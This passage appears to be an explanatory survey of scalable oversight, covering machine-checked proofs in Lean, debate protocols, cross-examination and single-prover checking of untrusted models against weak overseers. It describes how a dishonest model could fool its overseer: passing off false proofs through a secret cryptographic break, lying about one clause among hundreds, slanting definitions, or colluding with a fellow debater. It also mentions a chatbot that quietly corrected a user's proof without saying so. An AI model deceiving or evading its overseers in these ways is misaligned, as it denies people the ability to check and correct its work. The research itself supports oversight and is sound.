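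One training method has the model imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted, and the other rewards the model when the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues tested the first on greatest common divisors with a transformer of 6.7 million weights. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60 is 4, the model can supply 2 and −7. The verifier checks that 4 divides both 212 and 60, and that 2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4. Any common divisor of 212 and 60 must divide 2 × 212 − 7 × 60, and therefore 4, so none can be larger than 4.

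After this training, the model was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. When the training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, it proved 96.7% of its answers. Giving a correct answer and proving it are evidently different skills, so a developer who wants checkable answers has to train the model to prove them too.

How much computation the verifier needs depends on the protocol, but Amit and colleagues stress that it must be less than the honest prover needs. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way of training reasoning models, as an implementation of their second method. Many of those rewards come from a known answer or a set of software tests. Wrong code can pass a test suite, so these rewards often lack a soundness guarantee.

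If nobody can write a verifier by hand, a developer can train one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train a weak trusted model to question a stronger one about whether its code meets a plain-English specification. The trained verifier may do well on average but still accept particular wrong programs, and no theorem limits how often this happens. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person reviewing a model's answer can also make mistakes, whereas classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

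### Machine-checked mathematics

Formal mathematics is the clearest case so far of a small checker overseeing a far stronger system. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a smoothly forced fluid can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into code for the proof assistant Lean and verifying it.

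Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks whether a proof is valid, compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. This check requires no knowledge of fluids and doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the code, so an untrusted model can do the formalization too. Other people can repeat the check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the formal proof of the 9/4 exponent and ran it through two separate checking programs, one in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted all 95,910 declarations.

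In complexity theory, a formal proof is an NP certificate for the claim that a statement has a proof of at most a given length. Formal proofs used to take so much work that few people wrote them. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes earlier projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. By September 2026, Anthropic could formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without attracting much attention.

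*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the cost of formal verification has fallen by four orders of magnitude, and suggests uses outside mathematics. One is to prove that a smart contract (an agreement written as a program) never imposes more than a certain liability. A client could ask for the same guarantee about the formal parts of the supply contract. The drafting model would have to find the proof, and the overseer would only have to run the checker.

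### A proof of the wrong statement

Lean verifies a theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem people meant. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch is more concerned about this mismatch than about bugs in Lean.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The chatbot corrected the mistake without mentioning it and returned a valid Lean proof, so the successful check did not show whether the user's own argument was valid. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's release. To bound a certain function, a lemma in the written Navier–Stokes proof requires control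 of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five.

They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The result covers every text, however ambiguous, but an overseer can refuse texts whose meaning it cannot determine, much as a compiler rejects programs it cannot show to be harmless.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the Navier–Stokes theorem, and the mismatches do not cast doubt on it. The mismatches matter to readers who want to learn from the written proof or build on its lemmas. An overseer that needs only the theorem can ignore the written proof, but it has to read the formal statement and the definitions that statement relies on. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to grade individual steps of written proofs, likewise requires each formal statement to match the original step.

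Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. For the 9/4 theorem, Maier describes a short, readable file that lists the allowed operations and defines the exponent. A tool called Comparator can check that the long proof establishes exactly the statement in that file. The file leaves out division, which OpenAI's written theorem allows. The omission doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, but a reader of the short file can catch discrepancies like it.

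Letting the drafting model define the terms of the supply contract would be riskier. The model could define "liability" to exclude promises to cover another party's losses, and then prove that liability never exceeds £1 million. The proof would be valid, but the client could still lose far more. A lawyer would have to approve the definition first, a small task that the checker cannot do.

### Questions without a certificate

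The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general claim that verification is easier than generation. The claim holds for problems in NP, but theorists put a problem in NP because its solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, Wentworth points out that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

Christiano replied that an overseer can ask for a program that obviously halts and reject any other. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

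Wentworth answered that these jobs look easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software has no security holes, especially if the author is trying to hide one. Christiano agreed that finding a hidden hole is hard, but pointed out that checking a claimed hole is usually quick, so another AI system could search for holes and show them to the overseer.

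This helps a good deal, but a short certificate can often show only that a program has a hole, and usually can't show that it has none. An overseer that fixes every reported hole therefore still doesn't know whether any remain. It would have to rely on the searcher to report everything the searcher finds, or require software that comes with a formal proof of security.

The two also disagree about how much of what people care about is easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that if verification were generally easy, delegation would be viable in a deep and general sense. But while a buyer can easily check a chair's height, it is much harder to check whether the chair will cause back pain after a year, so a manufacturer competing for buyers has more reason to get the height right. Similarly, an overseer can check the sums in the supply contract today but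 may learn only in court whether the liability clause protects the client.

Christiano's reply works well where the overseer can reject anything unclear and still have candidates left, as with programs that must halt, but less well where every candidate is unclear. For example, a client can send back a contract that is hard to read, but no redraft will prove that the deal is fair.

### Cryptography and stronger provers

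Another weakness of succinct arguments is that they are sound only if the prover cannot break the cryptography behind them. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not break this cryptography, which relies on other assumptions, such as that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. But AI systems may overturn some of those assumptions too.

Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) returns to Fortnow's prediction of a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but where cryptography still works. Fortnow is running out of real-world problems, apart from code-breaking, that would still need P = NP. Even if cryptography withstands every published attack, an untrusted model might be the first to discover a new one, and it could use that attack to pass off a false proof to its overseer without anyone else knowing the attack exists.

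However, a model would have to break the system before the overseer checks its false proof. This makes the risk smaller than for encrypted messages, which an attacker can store now and read once the encryption is broken. An overseer can also avoid the cryptographic assumptions by using the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which is sound against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. But the overseer then has to exchange messages with the model, and the protocol saves little work on long sequential computations.

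### Why the algebra needs the whole computation

In the sum-check example, the verifier computed *g* at *x* = 50, although *x* stands for a fact that can only be true (1) or false (0). It could do this because *g* was a written formula. Suppose instead that part of the condition is whether a lawyer would call a clause reasonable, given the facts. The lawyer can answer if the goods arrived late (1) or on time (0), but can't answer for a lateness of 50.

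The lawyer is an oracle, and the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize. With a random oracle, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1. The gap can be large. Computational Complexity reports that in 2026 Bouland and colleagues found an oracle for which some problems that a quantum computer can solve quickly have no interactive proof, although all such problems lie within PSPACE.

The doubly efficient protocol and succinct arguments have the same limitation, because both require a complete description of the computation. A user can add a lawyer's verdict to Lean as an axiom, but Lean will then accept the verdict without checking it. Ordinary certificates still work when the computation relies on an oracle, such as a lawyer. If the model's certificate is a pair of clauses that a lawyer would supposedly find contradictory, the overseer can show the pair to a lawyer.

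AISI researchers therefore use a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. They don't treat it as a strict test, because "non-relativizing" has no precise definition here and a result that relativizes may still be useless. The rule applies when people, or something like them, do the verifying. Hand-written verifiers such as those of Amit and colleagues can use the algebraic methods, because every step of their task is available as a formula or program.

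A developer could also train a neural network to imitate the lawyer. The network's computation is fully written out, so the algebraic protocols would apply to it. But they would prove only what the network would output for a clause, and an untrusted model could look for clauses on which that output differs from the lawyer's judgment.

A polynomial-time verifier with two competing provers, as in debate, can again decide every problem in PSPACE, whatever the oracle. Some single-prover protocols also allow oracles, but only for certain kinds of task.

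## The view that two equally strong models can inform a weak judge

A judge who can't find the flaw in a strong model's answer may still recognise it when another strong model points it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method based on this idea, in which two models, Alice and Bob, play a game judged by a person.

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
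2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help its opponent.

One of their examples is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but it can still be informative because each side aims for its opponent's weakest point.

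Neither model has to defend a lie, since each chooses its own answer and the two may agree. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both models, and developers might reach that strategy by training a model against copies of itself, as they did with AlphaZero.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues analyse the game by replacing the person with a polynomial-time program *H*. In the earlier example, the client and the supplier take turns settling the contract's 300 facts, and the question is whether the client can avoid a penalty. Alice argues that the client can and makes the client's choices, while Bob argues the opposite and makes the supplier's. After 300 moves every fact is settled, and *H* only has to check whether the contract imposes a penalty in that one case.

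If the client has a winning strategy, Alice can follow it and win against anything Bob does. Otherwise Bob has a strategy that forces a penalty. So when both play optimally, the result of this one case shows whether the client has a winning strategy, which is a question about some 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases.

In symbols, Alice is defending the formula

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …),

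where *q* is the question, ∃ means "for some choice of" and ∀ means "for every choice of". The order of the choices matters. Suppose the client owes a penalty unless it inspects the goods exactly when the supplier ships early. A client that decides after the supplier can always avoid the penalty, but one that has to decide first never can, because the supplier will do the opposite.

Every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this kind, with polynomially many choices, so debate can settle all of them. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE in polynomially many moves, because a machine with polynomial memory can play through all the possible debates one after another and work out who wins. Theorists write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

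| Statements before the judge decides | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

A judge who checks a single answer can decide only problems in NP, and has no general way to confirm that the client is safe against every reply. If the models make more statements, the same judge can decide problems beyond NP.

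The result relativizes because the proof treats *H* as a black box. By the end, every fact is simply true or false, unlike in the sum-check protocol, so *H* can ask a lawyer an ordinary question and use the answer.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues give a second example that shows how much the theorem requires of the debaters. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To defend the claim, Alice divides the range in half and gives a count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks it. After 1,000 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

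But an honest Alice has to know the true count, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to compute it. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. It shows that the judge's weakness need not be the limiting factor. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, since they don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

When a question is too hard for the debaters, the debate proposal calls for the judge to reward a model that admits ignorance and can defend the admission. If the question is who wins a long board game, one debater, Alice, might say that the game can't be settled within 100 moves. She and the other debater, Bob, then play the game, with Alice trying to delay the end and Bob trying to win quickly.

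The theorem also assumes optimal play. In the contract game, Alice makes 150 moves. If each move has a 99% chance of being right and Bob punishes every mistake, Alice wins from a winning position about 22% of the time. Real debates may be more forgiving, because a model can often recover from a poor argument. Irving and colleagues hope that models that play nearly optimally will try to be honest, even if they sometimes miss a point, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

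A third assumption is that one debater argues for the truth. This is always so in the theorem, because one side must say yes and the other no. When the models choose their own answers, both could give the same false one. Either could then win by switching to the truth, but only if it knows the truth and can convince the judge. Chen and colleagues find this assumption particularly worrying, and also doubt that two models would have equal abilities and the right incentives.

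Finally, *H* makes no mistakes about the final position, but human judges do, and they may hold on to a false belief whatever Bob says. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges, which helps if the judges' errors are independent but not if most people share the false belief.

### Debates that real models could carry out

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power with *doubly-efficient debate*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024. Suppose a procedure takes *T* steps and sometimes consults an oracle, which represents human judgement. The honest debater must win with little more work than it takes to run the procedure, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge asks people must not grow with *T*.

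In the basic protocol, Alice claims that procedure *M* gives the answer 1 on input *x*, and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the run, with one entry for each step. The last entry is the answer.
2. Bob names one step as wrong and lists the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and carries out that one step. If the step consults the oracle, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the entry is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

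If Alice's transcript is correct, every step passes the judge's check, so Bob loses no matter how much computing power it has. If the answer is wrong, an honest Bob runs the procedure once and finds the first entry in Alice's transcript that differs from its own result. All the earlier entries are right, so this one doesn't follow from them, and it fails the judge's check.

Each honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time. The judge needs O(*l* log *T*) time, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and asks a constant number of questions. For a transcript of one million steps and questions of 1,000 symbols each, Alice and Bob each do about 20 million steps of work, ignoring constants. The judge does about 20,000 steps and asks a lawyer one question, while someone who repeated the whole procedure might have to ask up to a million questions. For a transcript of ten billion steps,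 the judge does only about 33,000 steps and still asks one question.

In this protocol, Alice must fix the transcript before Bob replies, and the judge must be able to look up single entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another protocol for a judge who reads everything the debaters write. Alice states the full contents of *M*'s memory halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. A run of a million steps takes 20 rounds. If *M* uses *S* cells of memory, the judge needs O(*S* log *T*) time, or about 200,000 steps for this run with 10,000 cells. The best known protocol with a single prover takes about *S*² steps, which is 100 million in this example before logarithmic factors, and it doesn't work with an arbitrary oracle.

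The debate can be about checking a contract, even though no one can write down a procedure for drafting a good one. Alice supplies the draft and a step-by-step argument that it serves the client, and *M* is the procedure for going through that argument. If Bob objects to the reasoning about clause 212, the lawyer reads that passage of the argument without reading the other 299 clauses.

This works only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. If a model correctly predicts that a clause will fail in court but can't explain why in steps that people can judge, the theorem doesn't apply. The debaters also have to predict the lawyer's verdict at every step, because asking the lawyer each time would use up the time that debate is meant to save. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that these predictions are accurate and leave open what happens if they are only approximately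 right.

They intend people to answer the judge's questions only during training. After release, the two models still debate, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When people give different verdicts

Two lawyers may disagree about the same clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat a verdict as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. A dishonest Alice can exploit this. Suppose each of 100 clauses would seem reasonable to half of all lawyers. A transcript with 100 favourable verdicts looks plausible at every step, but its probability is about 10⁻³⁰. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 and left it open.

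Under the new protocol, Alice no longer makes the choice and states only the probability of a "yes" at each step. Each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1, chosen at random, without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which is random as long as at least one debater is honest. The verdict is "yes" if this result is no larger than Alice's stated probability. If Bob thinks that probability is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then puts this one question to many people.

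Small errors are harder to deal with, because a million probabilities could each be wrong by one in a million, too little for any judge to notice, and together reverse the answer. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no verdict's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the procedure answers "yes" changes by less than *K* × δ. Small errors hardly affect an average of many people's answers, but if the result depends on whether an odd number of people said "yes", a single changed answer reverses it.

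| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed verdicts | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Transcript, fixed verdicts | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Transcript, random verdicts | O(*K*² *T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

When verdicts are random, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this rate. The protocol saves human effort only when *K* is well below √*T*, which is 1,000 when *T* is a million steps.

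The constants also matter. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million verdicts on the disputed question, because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. A million-step procedure involves at most a million questions, so the protocol would save effort only on much longer runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably did not try to make the constants small, and a judge who tolerates larger errors needs far fewer people. For example, about 70 lawyers are enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, whether three quarters of the profession would object to a clause.

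### How many bits the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, return to debaters with unlimited computing power and count the bits the judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit of a million gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then the values of the gate and its two inputs. That makes 23 bits, or log *s* + 3 for a circuit of *s* gates.

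The same trick shortens any debate. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would have done to decide it. Bob points to a mistake in that computation, and the judge checks only that part. If the computation is a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, the judge reads only 63 bits.

So O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the input, are enough for every problem in PSPACE and for problems that also need a polynomial-length advice string. The judge can't do much better, since any question whose answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires at least about 20 bits.

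However, the number of bits doesn't measure human effort, since one bit may record a lawyer's verdict on a difficult clause. The 2026 paper leaves open how questions to people would change the count and whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

### Debate among other proposals

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an obstacle that the formal game leaves out. They ran debates between people on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters could often evade challenges to their claims by saying they had meant something else.

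As a remedy, the team introduced *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim, before it knew the objection. The opponent must either settle the details in advance, which gives the other side something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can only approximate this, but a developer can do it with a language model by deleting the later messages from its context.

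With cross-examination, debate can in theory also handle problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a witness that may be exponentially long. Alice commits to a witness without showing it to the judge, and Bob asks separate copies of Alice about individual entries. The copies can't coordinate, so they will contradict each other unless their answers fit one fixed witness.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger ranked alignment proposals by the hardest class of problems they could settle in ideal conditions, assuming that the person can solve any problem in P, the models are arbitrarily powerful, and training finds the best possible strategy. His *Weak HCH accesses EXP* soon revised the entry for *amplification*, in which a person splits a question into smaller ones and passes them to a model that has learned to imitate that person with the same help. HCH is the resulting tree of people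 who consult copies of themselves.

| Proposal | Class it reaches |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification | EXP (exponential time) |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification with pointers to texts of any length | Every problem that some machine can decide |

Irving and colleagues expected amplification to match debate because they considered only trees of polynomial depth, but Hubinger allows exponential depth. To follow a very long run of a machine, the person asks what one tape cell contains at one step, and the model works this out from the answers to a few questions about earlier steps. Each question stays short because even an exponentially large step number has only polynomially many digits.

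The entries are lower bounds, so a proposal may reach further than the table shows. A higher entry doesn't mean a method is safer or easier to train. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in EXP take exponential time by any method, so no real model could play the ideal strategy for them. The ranking measures how much a weak judge limits each proposal if everything else goes perfectly.

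### Parity between the debaters

In a debate, the judge doesn't need as much time or memory as the models. In the million-step example, the judge does about a thousandth of the work. But Irving and colleagues say the debaters should be roughly equal in strength, because if Alice is much stronger, she may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute.

Doubly-efficient debate requires slightly less than equal strength. The honest debater only has to be able to carry out the task, and an opponent with a thousand times more computing power gains no advantage. However, this holds only for arguments that one side can write out in full and the other can check. Without such a transcript, a dishonest model may be able to build an argument with a flaw that even an equally strong opponent can't find.

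So a small trusted model can't simply take Bob's place. Suppose it has time to check only 10,000 of the million steps, and Alice has made one false step. If the trusted model picks steps at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one. More time would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make up for knowledge the model lacks.

The easiest way to get an equally strong opponent is to use a second copy of Alice. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each copy see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, so that Bob would notice a deliberate lie even if it couldn't prove it to the judge. But two copies are likely to share blind spots, and Bob is as untrusted as Alice. The developer has to rely on the competition between them, which protects the judge only as long as each copy tries to win rather than help the other deceive the judge.

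## The view that one untrusted model is enough for some tasks

Debate protects the overseer only if one of the two models argues for the truth. Single-prover protocols such as the one behind IP = PSPACE don't need that assumption, but they do not relativize, so they fail when the computation includes questions to an outside source, such as a lawyer. Several papers from 2026 examine when one untrusted model is still enough.

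### When every answer matters

Suppose a client will sign a contract only if a lawyer would call all 300 clauses reasonable. The untrusted model says a lawyer would, but clause 212 is unreasonable. If the overseer shows a lawyer ten clauses chosen at random, there is a one in thirty chance that clause 212 is among them. The lawyer would have to read 200 clauses for a two in three chance of seeing it. Questioning the model doesn't help much, because it can tell the truth about the other 299 clauses and lie only about this one. In a debate, the opponent would name clause 212.

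*Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (2026) describes a theorem about a problem of this kind, which Fortnow and Sipser proved in 1988. The oracle is a table with exponentially many entries, and the question is whether they are all 1. A single 0 changes the answer, but a dishonest prover can always direct the verifier to entries that are 1, so no polynomial-time verifier can reliably answer the question with one prover.

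No real model could read such a table either, but Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that the obstacle remains for computations that take only polynomial time. When the oracle's answers are random, no single-prover protocol lets an overseer check every such computation with much less work than the computation itself takes. This is true even if the overseer needs protection only from provers with limited computing power. The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if the output depends on every answer being right, the overseer has to check every answer.

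### Two provers that cannot communicate

MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide by comparing the answers of several provers that cannot communicate with each other. Unlike debaters, the provers may all be on the same side and agree on a strategy beforehand.

Whether a second prover helps with some oracle that IP cannot handle was an open question from Fortnow's 1989 thesis until two results answered it in 2026. Both concern *Forrelation*, a problem about two functions *f* and *g* that take strings of *n* bits to +1 or −1. The question is whether *f* is correlated with the Fourier transform of *g*, which one measures by

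forr(*f*, *g*) = 2^(−3*n*/2) × Σ *f*(*x*) (−1)^(*x*·*y*) *g*(*y*).

The sum runs over all pairs of strings *x* and *y*, and *x*·*y* is the number of positions where both have a 1. A quantum computer can detect a correlation with very few queries to the functions. In *Open Problems Related to Quantum Query Complexity*, Aaronson (2021) suggested Forrelation as a candidate for a problem that quantum computers can solve easily but that has no interactive proof relative to an oracle.

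Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved the suggestion right in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*. In any protocol, the best possible prover convinces a polynomial-time verifier almost as often when the functions are random as when they are correlated, with a difference that shrinks exponentially with *n*. Oral and Podder (2026), in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, extended this to a version of the problem that a quantum computer solves with certainty in three queries, so the result does not depend on allowing the quantum computer occasional errors.

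A few months earlier, *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had shown that two provers are enough. In its protocol, the proof is an enormous table that describes the quantum computer's state after each operation. The verifier can check an operation by comparing a handful of entries and querying the oracle at most once. It asks the first prover for all the entries it needs and the second for one of them, chosen at random. Since the second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, it cannot adjust its answer to fit a lie by the first.

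This is evidence about what is possible in principle, and it uses an artificial oracle. The provers also seem to need more power than a quantum computer has. Extra provers don't always help, either. Aaronson and colleagues note that cooperating provers fail on Fortnow and Sipser's table no matter how many there are, although an opposing debater could point to the 0. A single prover has an advantage because it can fit each answer to the questions it has already heard. An overseer that can take away this advantage may be able to check more.

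### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the task. They call a computation ε-*robust* if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. If changing one answer changes a later question, they work out the new question and count only the directly changed answers toward ε.

Suppose a checking procedure asks lawyers a million questions about a long contract, and its verdict holds even if 1% of the answers are false. In the simplest protocol, the overseer proceeds as follows.

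1. The model runs the whole procedure, records every question and answer, and sends a hash of the record. It can no longer change an entry without breaking the hash function.
2. The model gives a succinct argument that the procedure, with these recorded answers, produces the claimed verdict.
3. The overseer picks entries at random. The model reveals them, with evidence that they match the hash, and the overseer puts the same questions to a lawyer.

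If the verdict is wrong, more than 10,000 of the million answers must be false, because fewer could not have changed it. Each random check then has a probability below 0.99 of missing the false answers. The probability that all 460 checks miss them is below 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%.

The number of checks depends on robustness, not on the length of the computation. A procedure with a billion questions would also need about 460 checks, while robustness of 10% would require 44 and robustness of 0.1% about 4,600. Debate needs only one question to a lawyer, about 459 fewer, because an honest opponent points out where to look.

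In the table, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the full computation, *D* is the depth of its circuit and *n* is the length of the input. In the first two protocols, the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ). If later questions depend on earlier answers, *d* is the number of levels of dependence. The entries leave out logarithmic factors and some factors for security and question length.

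| Task | Sound against | Overseer's time | Oracle questions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ/ε | *D* |
| Robust, later questions depend on answers | Any prover | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ*d*/ε | *dD* |
| Robust, either kind | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | *n* | 1 | log *n* |

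The first two protocols use no cryptography, and the overseer takes longer as a result. With a million questions, robustness of 1% and a depth of 100, the term εℓ*D* alone is a million steps. A procedure that is robust to 1% of false answers is also robust to 0.1%, so the overseer can use the lower figure. That cuts the term to 100,000 steps but requires ten times as many questions. The change is worthwhile if the computation it saves costs more than the extra work by lawyers.

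When later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest model has more opportunities to cheat, because altering an early answer changes which later questions are correct. Chen and colleagues have the model start by sending a short checksum of the record for each level. The overseer then checks the levels from last to first, which is why the overhead grows with *d*.

### Oracles that are polynomials

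The last protocol in the table does not need robustness and can catch a single false answer among a million. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field.

The model commits to two polynomials, *G* for the questions and *F* for the answers. *G*(1) is the first question and *F*(1) is its answer, and so on. If the answers are right, *F*(*z*) equals the oracle's answer to *G*(*z*) for every *z*, including values that don't correspond to any question in the computation. The overseer picks a random *z*, has the model reveal *F*(*z*) and *G*(*z*), and makes one oracle query to compare them. If even one answer is false, *F*(*z*) and the oracle's answer to *G*(*z*) are different polynomials in *z* and agree at only a few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the comparison misses a false answer with a probability of about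 3 × 10⁻³¹.

The random *z* almost never gives a real question, so the oracle has to answer queries that have no ordinary meaning, which a lawyer can't do. Chen and colleagues suggest using the protocol with databases, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the extended value at a random point generally depends on every entry. Someone the overseer trusts would have to supply that value or compute it from the whole database. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but nobody seems to have shown yet that human judgement has such a structure.

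### Rewinding the model

A hash stops the model from changing its record between questions, but only if the hash function is secure. Guan and colleagues achieve the same thing without cryptography by rewinding the model.

Once the model has completed its record, the overseer saves the model's state and restores it before each question about an entry. Saving the state therefore fixes the model's answer to each possible question, just as if the model had handed over the full record. If the model makes random choices, the saved state must include the source of randomness.

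A restored copy of a model can serve as a second prover that has no access to the first prover's conversation. Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs can settle the same problems as proofs with several provers. Relative to the oracle of Bouland and colleagues, an overseer that can rewind a model can therefore check claims that it could not check through ordinary conversation with that model.

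Rewinding is also more efficient than the general method for replacing it with two provers, which divides the chance of catching a lie by the number of queries to the prover. If an overseer makes 100 queries and catches a lie two thirds of the time, the two-prover version catches it 0.7% of the time, so the overseer must repeat it many times.

The protocol for robust computations has three steps.

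1. The model runs the computation and records every oracle answer and the value of every gate. It then expands this record with an error-correcting code. Two different records might differ in a single entry, but their encoded versions differ in a fixed fraction of places.
2. The overseer reads a few places, rewinding the model before each question. This is enough to confirm that the encoded version is close to that of a valid record with the claimed output.
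3. The overseer picks random oracle questions, recovers each question and its answer from the encoded record with the model's help, and compares the answers with the oracle's.

Let *S* be the number of gates in the computation, and *n* and *m* the lengths of the input and output. The overseer reads the description of the computation once, which takes about *n* + *m* + *S* steps. Each check after that takes about *n* + *m* + 1/ε steps and O(1/ε) oracle questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The honest model needs O(*n* + *m* + *S*) steps plus about 1/ε, so apart from the 1/ε term, proving takes only a constant factor more steps than computing. The overseer and the model exchange messages for O(log(*n* + *m* + *S*)) rounds.

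For a computation with 10¹² gates, a million input bits, a short output and robustness of 1%, a check takes the overseer about a million steps. This time does not grow with the depth of the computation or the number of questions in it, as it does in Chen and colleagues' protocols without cryptography.

One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, and five runs bring this below 1%. At 1% robustness, each run uses 180 oracle questions, so five runs use 900. The proof also assumes that each oracle question is very short compared with the computation, which fits a question about one clause better than one about a whole contract.

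### Handwritten digits and hash functions

Guan and colleagues implemented the protocol and tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that takes as input only six of an image's non-zero pixels and gets the digit right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image, then output whether most of them supported a given digit. The tests used 50 images and between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views.

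The overseer made a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, which agrees with the sampling argument. The median robustness was about 31%, so each check had at most about a 69% chance of missing a wrong result, and the chance that all 76 missed it was at most about one in two trillion.

| Views | Oracle queries by the overseer | Direct evaluation | Overseer's time compared with direct evaluation |
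|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 times as long |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238 microseconds | 4 times as long |
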